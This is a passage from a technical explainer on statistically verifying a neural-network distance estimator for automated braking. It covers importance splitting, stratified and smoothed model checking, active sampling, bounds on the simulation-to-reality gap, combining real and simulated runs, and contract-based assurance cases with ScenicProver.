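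Suppose there are six levels, and one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The engineers simulate 5,400 runs and save the simulator's state whenever a run first reaches level 1, which gives about 540 saved states. They start 5,400 new runs from states picked at random among these, save the states in which runs reach level 2, and continue until the last level. The estimate is the product of the six fractions, about 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. If the stages were independent, its squared relative error would be

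6 × (1 − 0.1) / (5,400 × 0.1) = 0.01,

which corresponds to an error of 10%. The total is 32,400 partial runs instead of 10⁸ full ones. In practice, the error is larger because many runs share the same saved state.

According to *Model Checking as Control* (2015), the variance is smallest when the steps are about equally likely. If five of the six steps had a probability of one half, the last would have a probability of 1 in 31,250, and the same precision would take about 19 million runs, split equally among the stages.

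The procedure above is called Fixed Effort because each stage has the same number of runs. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) contrasts it with RESTART, which splits a run when it rises to a new level and removes the extra copies when they fall back. Both need an importance function, which gives each state a number that should be higher when the failure is more likely from that state. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that earlier automatic methods for deriving this function are ineffective when the failure depends on an unlikely sequence of timings. It derives a function that uses the current timer values.

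Splitting also needs new randomness after each split. In the carmaker's Scenic program, the last random draw is the lead driver's braking force. Copies made after the driver starts to brake would all end the same way unless the engineers add another source of randomness, such as sensor noise.

Sudden failures cause the same underestimate as a poor proposal. Suppose that, in addition to the gradual collisions, two scenes in a million contain a trailer that the network never detects. The first stage has only 5,400 starting scenes, so it includes such a scene in about 1% of campaigns. In the other 99%, the estimate of q is about 10⁻⁶, although the true value is 3 × 10⁻⁶.

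*Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) cites the useful confidence intervals defined for splitting as an advantage over importance sampling. These intervals become accurate only as the number of runs grows, so they are not sound in the sense used for the Clopper–Pearson interval.

### Stratified estimates with one bound per cell

The trailer example shows that an overall figure depends on conditions that the engineers may have sampled too little. A map gives the satisfaction probability p(x) for each combination of conditions x, such as a particular rain intensity, sun angle and starting distance. The overall p is the average of p(x) over the input distribution.

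The simplest map divides the conditions into cells. With two levels of rain, two of sun angle and three of distance, the carmaker has 12 cells. It simulates a fixed number of runs in each, drawing all other details from the input distribution restricted to that cell. In this method, called stratified sampling, the overall estimate is the average of the cells' pass rates, weighted by each cell's share of the input distribution.

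Stratification saves few runs if the carmaker needs only the overall p. With rain 5% of the time and the earlier failure rates of 0.4% in dry runs and 4% in rainy ones, the best division puts 14% of the runs in rain and needs about 16% fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision. The larger benefit is that the engineers can choose how many runs each cell gets. A plain campaign of 1,000 runs would contain only about 50 in rain, too few to estimate the failure rate there precisely.

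As with separate contracts, the chances of error in the 12 cells' limits add up, so the carmaker divides δ by the number of cells, which is called the Bonferroni correction. To show p ≥ 0.99 in every cell at an overall confidence of 99%, the carmaker then needs

ln(0.01/12) / ln 0.99 = 705.5,

or 706 runs without a violation in each cell instead of 459, for a total of 8,472. If all the limits hold together, their weighted average is also a valid lower limit on the overall p, for any mixture of the cells, provided that driving within each cell stays the same.

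The correction adds few runs to each cell, since the number of runs per cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells. The main obstacle is the number of cells. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 cells, and 1,552 clean runs in each add up to about 92 million runs. Larger cells reduce the total, but each limit applies only to the average over its cell. For example, a cell covering all sun angles below 20° can pass even if the network usually fails in a narrow band around 4°.

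### Smoothed model checking

If a boundary between cells lies at 30 m, a run at a distance of 29 m is not used to estimate p(x) at 31 m. But if p(x) changes gradually, each run also provides information about p at nearby values of x, and a statistical model can use it. Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014) introduced this approach in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* for models of epidemics and chemical reactions, in which random events occur at certain rates. They proved that p(x) is smooth if the rates depend smoothly on x and polynomially on the state of the system.

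Their method uses a Gaussian process, which is a prior distribution over functions instead of over a single number. The function's values at any finite set of conditions have a joint normal distribution, and the covariance between the values at x and x′ is

σ² · exp(−(x − x′)²/λ²).

The amplitude σ sets how much the function varies, and the length scale λ sets how quickly the correlation between its values falls with distance. With λ = 10 m, the values at two distances 5 m apart have a correlation of 0.78, while at 30 m apart the correlation is almost zero. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the method models a transformed version of p(x) that can take any value. It then combines the prior with the pass-or-fail verdicts to estimate p(x), with an uncertainty band, for every x, including conditions that nobody simulated.

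Bortolussi and colleagues tested the method on a process with a known answer. The property was that fewer than four random events occur within one unit of time, and the unknown condition was the event rate. They simulated 46 rates and repeated the experiment 20 times for each number of runs.

| Runs per rate | True values outside the 95% band | Runs per rate for the same accuracy without smoothing |
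|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11 |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 34 |

Smoothing therefore saved the most when there was little data, but the bands then also missed the true value about twice as often as they should have.

In an epidemic model with two unknown rates, the method took 1.5 seconds to produce a map, compared with about 13 minutes for 5,000 runs at each of 256 points. It underestimated p(x) in one corner, where the probability changed steeply. Bortolussi and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption that p(x) is equally smooth everywhere.

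The smoothness theorem does not cover a neural network that receives rendered images. The network's reliability may drop abruptly at the angle where the sun enters the image, and a Gaussian process with a long length scale would smooth that drop into a gradual slope. The band around its estimate can then exclude the true p(x) on both sides of the drop, however many standard deviations the band covers.

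### Choosing the next condition to simulate

A regular grid wastes runs where the answer is already clear. Piho and Hillston (2021), in *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking*, let the current map decide where to simulate next. This is active sampling, and their loop has four steps:

1. Simulate runs at an initial set of conditions and fit the Gaussian process.
2. Draw many candidate conditions at random and group similar ones, so that the next batch isn't all in one place.
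3. Simulate the candidates with the largest uncertainty, or those where the map is steepest.
4. Refit the model and repeat until the computing budget runs out.

On the same kind of epidemic model, they started with 100 points and added 300. Choosing by uncertainty or by steepness gave an average error of 0.044, while choosing at random gave 0.049. The largest error fell from 0.21 with random points to 0.16 and 0.136. These are modest gains from a single example. (The printed root-mean-square errors, all above 0.5, can't be right, because they exceed the largest errors.)

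The carmaker cares mainly about whether p(x) reaches 0.99, so it can choose conditions where the band still contains 0.99. This is called level-set search, because it looks for the boundary of the region where the network is good enough. Piho and Hillston mention earlier work by Bortolussi and Silvetti that refined a grid this way, and note that the threshold has to be fixed in advance. The carmaker can meet this requirement because its threshold θ is part of the contract.

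A high threshold makes the boundary harder to locate. With ten runs at each condition, a condition with p(x) = 0.99 shows no violation 90% of the time, and one with 0.98 shows none 82% of the time. Pass-or-fail verdicts can therefore locate a boundary where reliability falls from 0.99 to 0.6, but can hardly locate one where it falls to 0.98. Each run's numerical score from the previous section contains more information than its verdict, so the carmaker could fit the Gaussian process to the scores instead and look for conditions where the worst errors approach 10%.

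### Bayesian safety validation of a runway detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combined active sampling with importance weights. The researchers tested a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from an approaching aircraft, and counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway. They varied the glide slope from 1° to 7° and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and rendered the images in the flight simulator X-Plane. A separate operational model described how likely each combination was, with most approaches close to 3°.

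Each round of the method chooses three new conditions. The first is where the Gaussian process is most uncertain, to find unknown failures. The second is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate that boundary more precisely. The third is drawn at random from the predicted failures, with probability proportional to its likelihood under the operational model. Early rounds favour likely conditions, and later rounds spread over the whole range.

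After 333 rounds, the researchers had simulated 999 approaches, of which 571 failed. They estimated the failure probability at 0.0058, and the estimate had settled after a little over 400 simulations. Plain sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs. The raw failure rate of 57% is almost 100 times the estimate, so treating actively chosen runs as if they came from the input distribution would greatly overstate the failure probability.

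To calculate 0.0058 from the map, Moss and colleagues laid a grid of 250,000 points over the two conditions. They added up the operational likelihood of the points where the Gaussian process predicted failure and divided by the total likelihood of all points. This step needs no further simulation, so the map is the only substantial source of error. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the true failure probability after 999 runs. With the same number of uniformly chosen points, the errors were 26%, 17% and 5%.

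The search needs all three kinds of choice. In a test with two separate failure regions and 90 runs, choosing only boundary points gave an error of 94%, compared with 3.6% for all three kinds. The error was higher with only boundary points because the search can then settle on one region and miss the other.

The figure for the runway detector has no confidence bound, its true value is unknown, and the researchers stress that it depends heavily on the operational model. The method counts a point as a failure only if the predicted failure probability is at least one half, which suits a system whose result depends only on the two mapped conditions. The carmaker's network also reacts to traffic, road surface and the look of the car ahead, so it might fail in 4% of runs at every point of the rainy half of the map. The grid calculation would then give a failure probability of zero. For systems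 with such randomness, Moss and colleagues instead use the weighted outcomes of the actual runs, with an interval based on the normal approximation.

### Confirming a region with fresh runs

A violation found by active sampling is real regardless of how the samples were chosen. The claim that a region is good enough needs more care, because the region was selected for its good results. Suppose the carmaker has 50 cells with 100 runs in each, and the true p is 0.98 in all of them. About seven cells will show no violation by chance. If the engineers merge these seven into a "good region", they have 700 runs without a violation, well above the 459 they need to claim p ≥ 0.99, even though p is 0.98.

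The remedy is to fix the region before testing it with new, independent runs. The carmaker writes down the region's limits, draws scenes from its input distribution and discards any that start outside the region. It then applies one of the tests for a fixed number of runs. A region with p = 0.98 has only a 0.01% chance of passing 459 new runs without a violation. The test's guarantee doesn't depend on the smoothness of p(x), the length scale or how the search chose its conditions. A poor map can lead to a failed test or an unnecessarily small region, but it doesn't raise the error probability.

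If the region fails, the engineers can add the new runs to the map and draw a smaller region, but they must test it on a fresh set of runs and divide δ among the attempts. A passing result applies to the average over the region, so the carmaker still needs separate bounds for any part that matters on its own, such as rain at night.

### Enlarging a verified region during training

Active sampling maps a finished network, and the failures it finds can also be used in training. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) alternates between training a neural controller on a set of scenarios and testing it on new random ones. It adds any failures to the training set and stops when a test finds none. The paper also tests 25 published controllers for simulated walking robots, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, for safety failures such as falling over. Only six passed at the carmaker's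 figures, a required probability of 0.99 at 99% confidence.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) extended this loop to enlarge the operating region while training the controller. The region is an ellipsoid of starting states, such as positions, angles and speeds. It starts as a small region certified using control theory for a simplified linear model of the system. Once a controller passes the statistical test there, the method stretches one axis of the ellipsoid, retrains the controller and tests it from scratch on the larger region. If the method can't find a controller that passes, it returns to the last one that did and stops stretching that axis. It ends when no axis can grow further.

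A run fails if the controller breaks a safety limit or if its performance falls below a stated minimum. The required probability of success is again 0.99, at 99% confidence. Every round uses the full δ, which gives bad controllers repeated chances to pass, but *SMC-ES* reports that a successful test takes well over 1,000 runs in a row without a failure. A controller whose true success probability is exactly 0.99 completes 1,000 such runs only 0.004% of the time.

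For a pole balanced on a cart, the final region was 6.14 times as large as the certified one, and for a drone with four rotors, it was 224 times as large. If these figures refer to volume, which the method tries to maximise, the axes grew by an average factor of about 1.57 in both cases, and the drone's figure is larger because it has twelve state variables while the cart has four. Four controllers trained by reinforcement learning all failed the same test on the enlarged regions, breaking safety limits in 7% to 20% of runs with the cart and 15% to 54% with the drone.

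The guarantee is for starting states drawn uniformly from the region, not for every state in it. The drone's original region makes up 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a controller could fail from every state in the original region and still meet the 1% limit. Curcio and colleagues tested the original region separately and found no violations. But a real drone spends much of its time near a steady hover, in the middle of the ellipsoid, where uniform sampling selects few states.

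The final region may not be the largest possible, because the method expands it along one axis at a time, and too long a step can make the method stop expanding the region in a direction too early. Even with 1,000 processor cores, training took about 2.5 hours for the cart and 14 hours for the drone. Both simulations require far less computation than one that renders camera images.

The carmaker could apply the same idea to its operating conditions, starting with dry weather and gaps of up to 40 m and extending one limit at a time. It should draw the test runs from its input distribution, restricted to the current region, because a uniform draw would give a gap of 79 m in heavy rain as much weight as everyday traffic.

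## How far results from the simulator hold in the real system

The bounds so far apply only to simulated runs. If a million simulated runs contain no violation, the carmaker can claim with 99% confidence that p is above 0.999995 in the simulator. But suppose the simulator never shows water droplets on the lens, and droplets make the network fail in 3% of real runs. Then p on the road is at most 0.97. The bound on the simulated p is still correct, but it accounts only for sampling error, so another million simulated runs would not bring the simulated p closer to the real one.

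The difference between simulation and reality is called the simulation gap, or reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of this gap and distinguishes two ways it can mislead engineers. Failures that occur only in the simulator are false alarms, which waste engineers' time, but a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, which can put an unsafe network on the road.

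### Where the gap arises

For a network that processes camera images, the most obvious source of differences between the simulator and the real system is the rendered image. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that real and synthetic images that look alike to people can still produce different responses inside a network. The carmaker's network might estimate distance partly from the shadow under a car, which the renderer may draw too sharply. A real camera also adds noise, motion blur and lens flare.

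A simulator's realism is hard to check, for example when it simulates rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes two approaches. Direct evaluation compares physical or statistical properties of simulated and real conditions. Indirect evaluation compares the output of a task, such as object detection, under both. The carmaker mainly needs indirect evaluation, because its contract is about distance estimates.

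The behavior of other drivers is a second source of difference between the simulator and the real system. Eisemann, Fehling-Kaschek and colleagues (2024), in *An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation*, report a significant shortage of real data on how human road users behave. If simulated drivers brake more gently than real ones, the simulation exposes the network to too few fast-closing gaps.

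Vehicle dynamics and timing affect whether simulator results hold in the real car because the car's movement determines the next image. If the network runs 0.1 seconds slower on the car's computer than in the simulator, a car at 30 m/s travels another 3 m before the estimate arrives. Near a braking threshold, a small timing difference can change the verdict even when a visible improvement in image quality may not.

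Researchers have studied these sources unevenly. Of the 235 studies, 84 dealt only with perception and 15 only with the behaviour of others. Only three reported measurements of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together, so there is little evidence on how errors in one lead to errors in another.

### The simplest transfer bound

Let η be the total variation distance between simulated and real runs. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. "The run satisfies the contract" is one such event, so

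p in reality ≥ p in simulation − η.

To show that p is at least 0.99 in reality, the carmaker must therefore show that it is at least 0.99 + η in simulation.

| η | Required p in simulation | Violation-free simulated runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 919 |
| 0.009 | 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 | 1 | no number is enough |

If the probability of satisfying the contract can be 0.01 lower in the real system than in the simulator, guaranteeing a real probability of at least 0.99 requires the simulator's probability, p, to be exactly 1. No finite number of runs can show that.

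For runs that include camera images, η is probably close to 1. If a classifier given equal numbers of real and simulated runs can tell them apart 99% of the time, η is at least 0.98. The bound is then useless, even if the network's estimates are equally good on both kinds of image. Samples of continuous data also can't show that η is small without further assumptions.

The contract depends only on the difference between the two pass rates, which may be much smaller than η. But the carmaker needs many real runs to measure that difference. The 459-run minimum applies to real runs as well, because a rule that accepts the network after fewer clean real runs can exceed the permitted error probability if the simulator is wrong. Any method that needs fewer real runs has to assume something about how simulation and reality are related.

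### Sampled bounds on the gap

One approach is to measure the gap between the simulator and the real system on a sample of real trials, then add it to the simulation. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) sent a robot to random positions, gave it random commands, and compared its movement over one time step with a simple model's prediction. The largest difference in the sample bounds nearly all future differences, by the same argument used for the smallest of 459 scores.

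For small wheeled robots, 600 trials gave an upper bound on at least 99.5% of one-step differences, with 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot, 100 trials gave a bound on 97% of them. The researchers then added a random disturbance no larger than the bound to every step of the model and looked for controllers that succeeded in at least 99% of these disturbed simulations, again with 95% confidence.

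On the real robots, the chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 wheeled-robot runs and all 10 legged-robot runs. On their own, these runs show only that the success rate is above 93% for wheeled robots and 74% for legged ones, at 95% confidence.

The guarantee for single steps doesn't carry over to whole runs. A simulated run could last 200 steps, so a bound that fails in 0.5% of steps can fail once per run on average. Without assuming that steps are independent, the researchers would need about 60,000 trials to cover every step in 99% of runs. The random disturbances also partly cancel out over a run, whereas a real error, such as a wheel that always pulls left, adds up. The guarantee also assumes that each state and command occurs as often as it did in the trials, but the controller determines which ones occur.

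Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the bound vary with the state and the command. Their function bounds the difference between a simple model's prediction and the average next state in a detailed, random simulator. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Cover all possible states with a grid of points.
2. At each point, try every command 1,000 times in the detailed simulator and average the results.
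3. Fit a simple function that lies above all the observed differences.
4. Add allowances for the error in the averages and for states between grid points.

The last step assumes that the simulator's randomness has limited variance and that neighbouring states lead to similar next states. In a test with a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, an earlier controller that ignored the randomness collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The formal guarantee, of about 96%, covers only the average path. The bound is also loose. It allows a position error of 0.112 m per step, eleven times as far as the robot can travel in one step.

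The method compares two models, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. Its conclusions apply to the real robot only if the detailed simulator is close to reality. The researchers leave measurements on real data to future work.

Both methods put bounds on states, such as positions and headings. The carmaker could use them for its vehicle and braking controller, but not for the network. Collecting the data for the TurtleBot took 8.7 hours, even though its state has only three numbers. A camera image has more than a million numbers, so no grid could cover the possible images.

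A bound on the robustness value avoids this problem, because it compares the scores of runs instead of their inputs. In *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) use the relation

lowest average real score ≥ lowest average simulated score − largest average gap,

where each average is over repeated runs under one test condition. A search based on a Gaussian process finds the two quantities on the right. It assumes that both vary smoothly with the test conditions, to a known degree, and that the noise has a known limit. The researchers applied it to a walking robot on several kinds of ground, and it gave repeatable results that distinguished between them.

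Many runs can violate the contract even when the average is good, so the carmaker could bound the gap in individual runs. It would drive real test runs, rebuild each one in the simulator, and record how much the largest real error exceeds the largest simulated error. If the excess never goes above 3 percentage points in 1,058 pairs, the carmaker can be 99.5% confident that it is at most 3 points in at least 99.5% of runs. The carmaker would then need another 1,058 simulated runs in which the error stays within 7%. Together, these results support the original claim of a 10% tolerance, p ≥ 0.99 and 99% confidence. This approach needs more than twice as many real runs as a direct test, so it is worthwhile only if the same measured gap applies to several networks, which is also an assumption.

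### Repeating simulated tests on a track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested how often simulated verdicts hold on a real test track. They built a digital copy of a track in California and simulated a self-driving car turning right while a pedestrian crosses hesitantly. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. They then repeated seven of the tests on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy, in 23 runs.

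| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision after the car's perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Only one of the safe tests disagreed with the simulation, a near miss at 1.94 m where the simulation had predicted 5.85 m.

The simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests, since five of eight runs were unsafe, compared with only 2% of simulated tests. But the 93.3% is weak evidence of safety. The 15 runs were repeats of only five tests, and even if they had been independent, an exact 95% interval for the proportion of unsafe runs would extend up to 32%. The track results also varied widely, with the smallest distance ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 m in five runs of one test.

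Fremont and colleagues then simulated four of the track runs again, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation in space or time. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. A small enough distance would have let the researchers transfer guarantees from simulation to the real car, but they concluded their simulator was not accurate enough. Possible causes included a slight slope that the simulator modelled poorly, less detailed laser data, and different computer hardware.

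These results describe driving software from January 2019 and a simulator of that time, so they provide little evidence of how well current simulators agree with reality. They still show how much time and labor track testing takes. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 459 repeats of one scenario would take about two working weeks. But the carmaker's input distribution contains many roads, speeds and kinds of weather, and each would need a new setup.

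### Combining real and simulated runs

Real runs are expensive, and simulated runs may give biased results. If the system tends to fail in the same scenes in simulation as in reality, engineers can combine simulated and real runs to get an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, with fewer real runs than they would need without the simulator.

Suppose the carmaker repeats 400 real runs in the simulator. The network passes 99.0% of the real runs and 99.5% of their simulated twins, so the simulator is too optimistic by 0.5 points. In 10,000 further simulated runs from the same distribution, the network passes 99.3%. The corrected estimate is

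0.993 + (0.990 − 0.995) = 0.988.

The simulator's bias cancels out on average because it affects the simulated twins of the real runs and the further simulated runs equally. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which corrects many easily obtained predictions with a few real measurements. Control variates multiply all the simulated results by a factor that minimizes the variance of the estimate.

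Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance for the best factor. With n pairs, k further simulated runs and a correlation of r between real and simulated results, the variance is the variance from n real runs alone, multiplied by

1 − r² · k/(k + n).

If k is very large, the remaining fraction of the variance is close to 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance to 36%, so 360 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 real runs alone. With 10,000 further simulated runs, the carmaker needs 384 pairs for that precision. With a correlation of 0.5, it would still need about 750 pairs.

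Rare violations make a high correlation hard to reach. If 1% of real runs and 1% of simulated runs fail, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 80% of the real failures also occur in the paired simulated runs. The carmaker would have only a handful of real failures to estimate this from. A smaller variance also doesn't reduce the minimum of 459 real runs needed for a sound verdict on p ≥ 0.99. The method is better suited to estimating averages, such as the mean of each run's largest error.

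In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) combined real and simulated trials to evaluate a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using confidence intervals that are valid for any number of runs. For a controller trained on a single task, 60 paired trials and 700 further simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the researchers' measure of trials saved, reaching that width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort.

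| Study | What the researchers measured | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badithela and colleagues | success of the single-task controller | 0.72 | over 25% of real trials saved |
| Badithela and colleagues | success of a general controller, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% of real trials saved |
| Badithela and colleagues | the same, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |
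| Luo and colleagues | closest distance to another car at junctions | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Luo and colleagues | speed error of a four-legged robot | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |

The junction result is probably so good because the simulator reconstructed each scene from a recording of the same drive. In the third row, the controller did well from all the remaining positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the small differences between objects. The carmaker could face the same problem, because its network also succeeds nearly all the time.

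To raise the correlation between simulated and real results, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulations with slightly different object positions for each real starting position. They found that confidence intervals from control variates can contain the true value less often than stated, because they rely on an estimated variance. In their tests, this problem got worse as they added simulations.

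To raise the low correlation between simulated and real results for the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small model on 50 of their 200 pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed. The correlation rose to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate.

A newer method, from *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), doesn't need pairs. It trains a predictor on older data, such as simulations, earlier versions of a system or drives in another country, then corrects it with real results from the current system. The predictor is only applied to runs left out of its training. For a block-stacking robot, combining 5,000 simulated runs with 100 real ones and 200 photographs of starting positions consistently reduced the variance. Estimates for a driving system in Germany had 15–20% less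 variance when the predictor also learned from drives in the United States. The largest reduction, 38.4%, came from a study of successive driving systems, where a more detailed simulation replaced real drives.

The older data may come from anywhere, but the runs in the final estimate must come from the distribution of conditions in which the system will operate. The same requirement applies to the paired methods. If the carmaker's real runs all take place on sunny test tracks, they correct the simulator's bias only for those conditions.

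### Validity domains

A simulator can be accurate under some conditions and inaccurate under others. *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups* (2024) defines a model's validity domain as the conditions under which its accuracy, by a stated measure, reaches a stated level. A model can be "sufficiently valid" for a particular use, but no model is valid in general.

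*Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) gives the example of a simplified vehicle model that merges the left and right wheels into one track and is valid for sideways accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s². If a test exceeds this range, its result doesn't count as valid, and the engineers have to update the required range and choose a suitable model.

The carmaker needs a separate domain of validity for each part of the simulator. The tyre model might be valid up to a certain braking force, and the rain model up to a certain intensity. To find the domain for rendered images, engineers can photograph cars at measured distances, render the same scenes, and compare the network's estimates on the photographs and the rendered images. This domain depends on the network as well as the renderer, since another network may react to different details. Checking each part separately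 doesn't prove that the parts work together, because timing and feedback can combine small errors into a large one.

The carmaker can exclude scenes that start outside the domain, but then its claim doesn't cover them. Runs that leave the domain later are more difficult to handle. If the network overestimates the distance, the car brakes late and hard, possibly harder than the tyre model allows. The carmaker should count such runs as violations, as it does with crashed simulations.

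### The case for simulation despite the gap

Much of developing a network doesn't require an exact value of p. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish between finding failures, comparing versions, giving a pass-or-fail verdict and estimating risk, and argue that each needs different evidence.

Comparing two versions of a network only requires the simulator to rank them correctly. Suppose it shows failure rates of 0.4% and 1%, and droplets on the lens add 3 percentage points to both in reality. The simulator greatly underestimates both rates but still identifies the better network. Badithela and colleagues cite growing evidence that rankings of robot controllers in simulation match real rankings. Researchers are also studying this for simulators that are themselves neural networks, such as the one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), which predicts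 the next camera images from a robot's actions. A ranking can still be wrong if the differences between simulation and reality affect one version more than another, for example because one network was trained on images from the simulator's renderer.

Finding faults requires even less accuracy. Engineers can check a simulated failure on a track, and a false alarm wastes a few test runs. In the 2020 study, the simulated failures that recurred on the track revealed real problems in the car's perception, prediction and planning.

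Simulation also covers situations that are too rare or too dangerous to test otherwise. A self-driving car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and every software update might require new evidence. A simulator can run 459 tests in which a child runs out from behind a lorry, although the network's input may differ slightly from what a real child would produce. Carmakers cannot run these tests with real children, and a dummy on a moving platform can only imitate the movements that the platform allows.

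## Using the estimate as an assumption in a system-level argument

The distance estimator's contract is one step in showing that the whole car brakes in time, and the other steps can often be proofs. Suppose the carmaker proves, for its braking controller and its model of the vehicle, that the car avoids a collision in every ten-second run that starts with a safe gap, provided the estimate stays within 10% of the true distance. The proof doesn't cover how often the estimate is that accurate. The campaign gives a lower bound on this, p ≥ 0.99 at 99% confidence. The estimator's accuracy is then a statistically discharged assumption, meaning that it rests on a sampled bound instead of a proof.

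The two steps can be combined because the proof holds for every run. If the network meets its contract during a run, that run has no collision, so collision-free runs are at least as common as runs that satisfy the contract. The carmaker can therefore claim, at 99% confidence, that at most 1% of runs end in a collision. The confidence stays the same because the proof adds no chance of error.

A limit of one collision per 100 ten-second episodes is far too weak for a car on the road. Goyal and colleagues found in CARLA that many inaccurate estimates do no harm, so the true rate is probably much lower. But every episode with an inaccurate estimate has to count as a possible collision in the argument, because the proof applies only while the estimate is accurate.

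### How ScenicProver combines evidence

*ScenicProver*, a tool that Vin and colleagues first presented in November 2025, automates such arguments. The engineer uses an extension of Scenic to describe the system as components with declared inputs and outputs, and writes a contract for each. The tool then combines the evidence for these contracts into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

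Every piece of evidence comes from what Vin and colleagues call a verification procedure. It takes a distribution over runs and a confidence level, and returns a lower bound, valid at that confidence, on the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The tool accepts three kinds of evidence:

- **Tests.** The tool simulates a number of runs fixed in advance and returns the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit.
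- **Proofs.** The tool returns 1 if Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirms that the contract holds on every run. Otherwise it returns 0. Lean proofs can cover only components written in a simple, loop-free part of Scenic.
- **Declared assumptions.** The engineer states a bound and a confidence, for example from a sensor's data sheet, and the tool marks the result as assumed.

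A bound for one contract also holds for any contract that the first one refines. A contract refines another if it applies at least as widely and every run that satisfies it also satisfies the other. A bound for a contract that requires an error of at most 10% is therefore also valid for an otherwise identical contract that allows up to 20%. The carmaker's step from accurate estimates to collision-free runs works the same way.

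Composition joins the contracts of different components. If perception violates its contract in at most 1% of runs and the brakes violate theirs in at most 2%, then at most 3% of runs contain either violation. In general, if the two lower bounds are p₁ and p₂, both contracts hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probability at least 0.99 and 0.98, the union bound guarantees that both do so with probability at least 0.99 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.97. Multiplying the two bounds would give 0.9702, but that requires the violations to be independent. The gain is tiny when violations are rare, so the union bound is the better choice. With ten components at 0.99 each, it guarantees only 0.90.

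The rule needs probabilities that refer to whole runs. Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, instead put the probability inside the guarantee. The carmaker's guarantee would then be "at every moment, the error is within 10% with probability at least 0.99". If errors are independent between frames, a network that only just meets this guarantee stays within 10% for 100 frames in a row 37% of the time. Such a guarantee can't support a proof that needs accuracy throughout the run. Hampus and Nyberg, in *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, define contracts over whole runs, including in continuous time. They give formal rules for checking that component contracts together imply a system contract, with emergency braking as an example.

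### Weak merge

There is no need to simulate scenes that a proof already covers. Weak merge, introduced by Vin and colleagues, combines a contract proved under some conditions with a contract tested under all others. The merged contract applies if either assumption holds, and requires only one of the two guarantees. If both contracts have the same guarantee, merging does not weaken it.

The tool draws scenes from the full input distribution. If a scene meets the proved contract's conditions, the tool counts it as a pass without simulating it. It simulates the rest and computes one Clopper–Pearson limit from all the results. If the proof covered 40% of the carmaker's scenes, a campaign of 459 scenes would need about 275 simulations. As with discarded scenes, the tool must be able to check the conditions from the starting scene.

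### The braking and drone case studies

In the braking example, a radar, a laser sensor and a camera each estimate the distance to the car in front, and a filter outputs the median. The radar's assumed specification covers lead cars at least 1.8 m wide, and the laser's covers weather without rain or snow. If both specifications apply, both readings are within 0.1 m of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera reports. This case covers 35% of the scenes. Another Lean proof shows that the controller brakes fully whenever the perceived gap is too small. Vin and colleagues assume that full braking slows the car as expected in at least 99% of runs, at 99.9% confidence.

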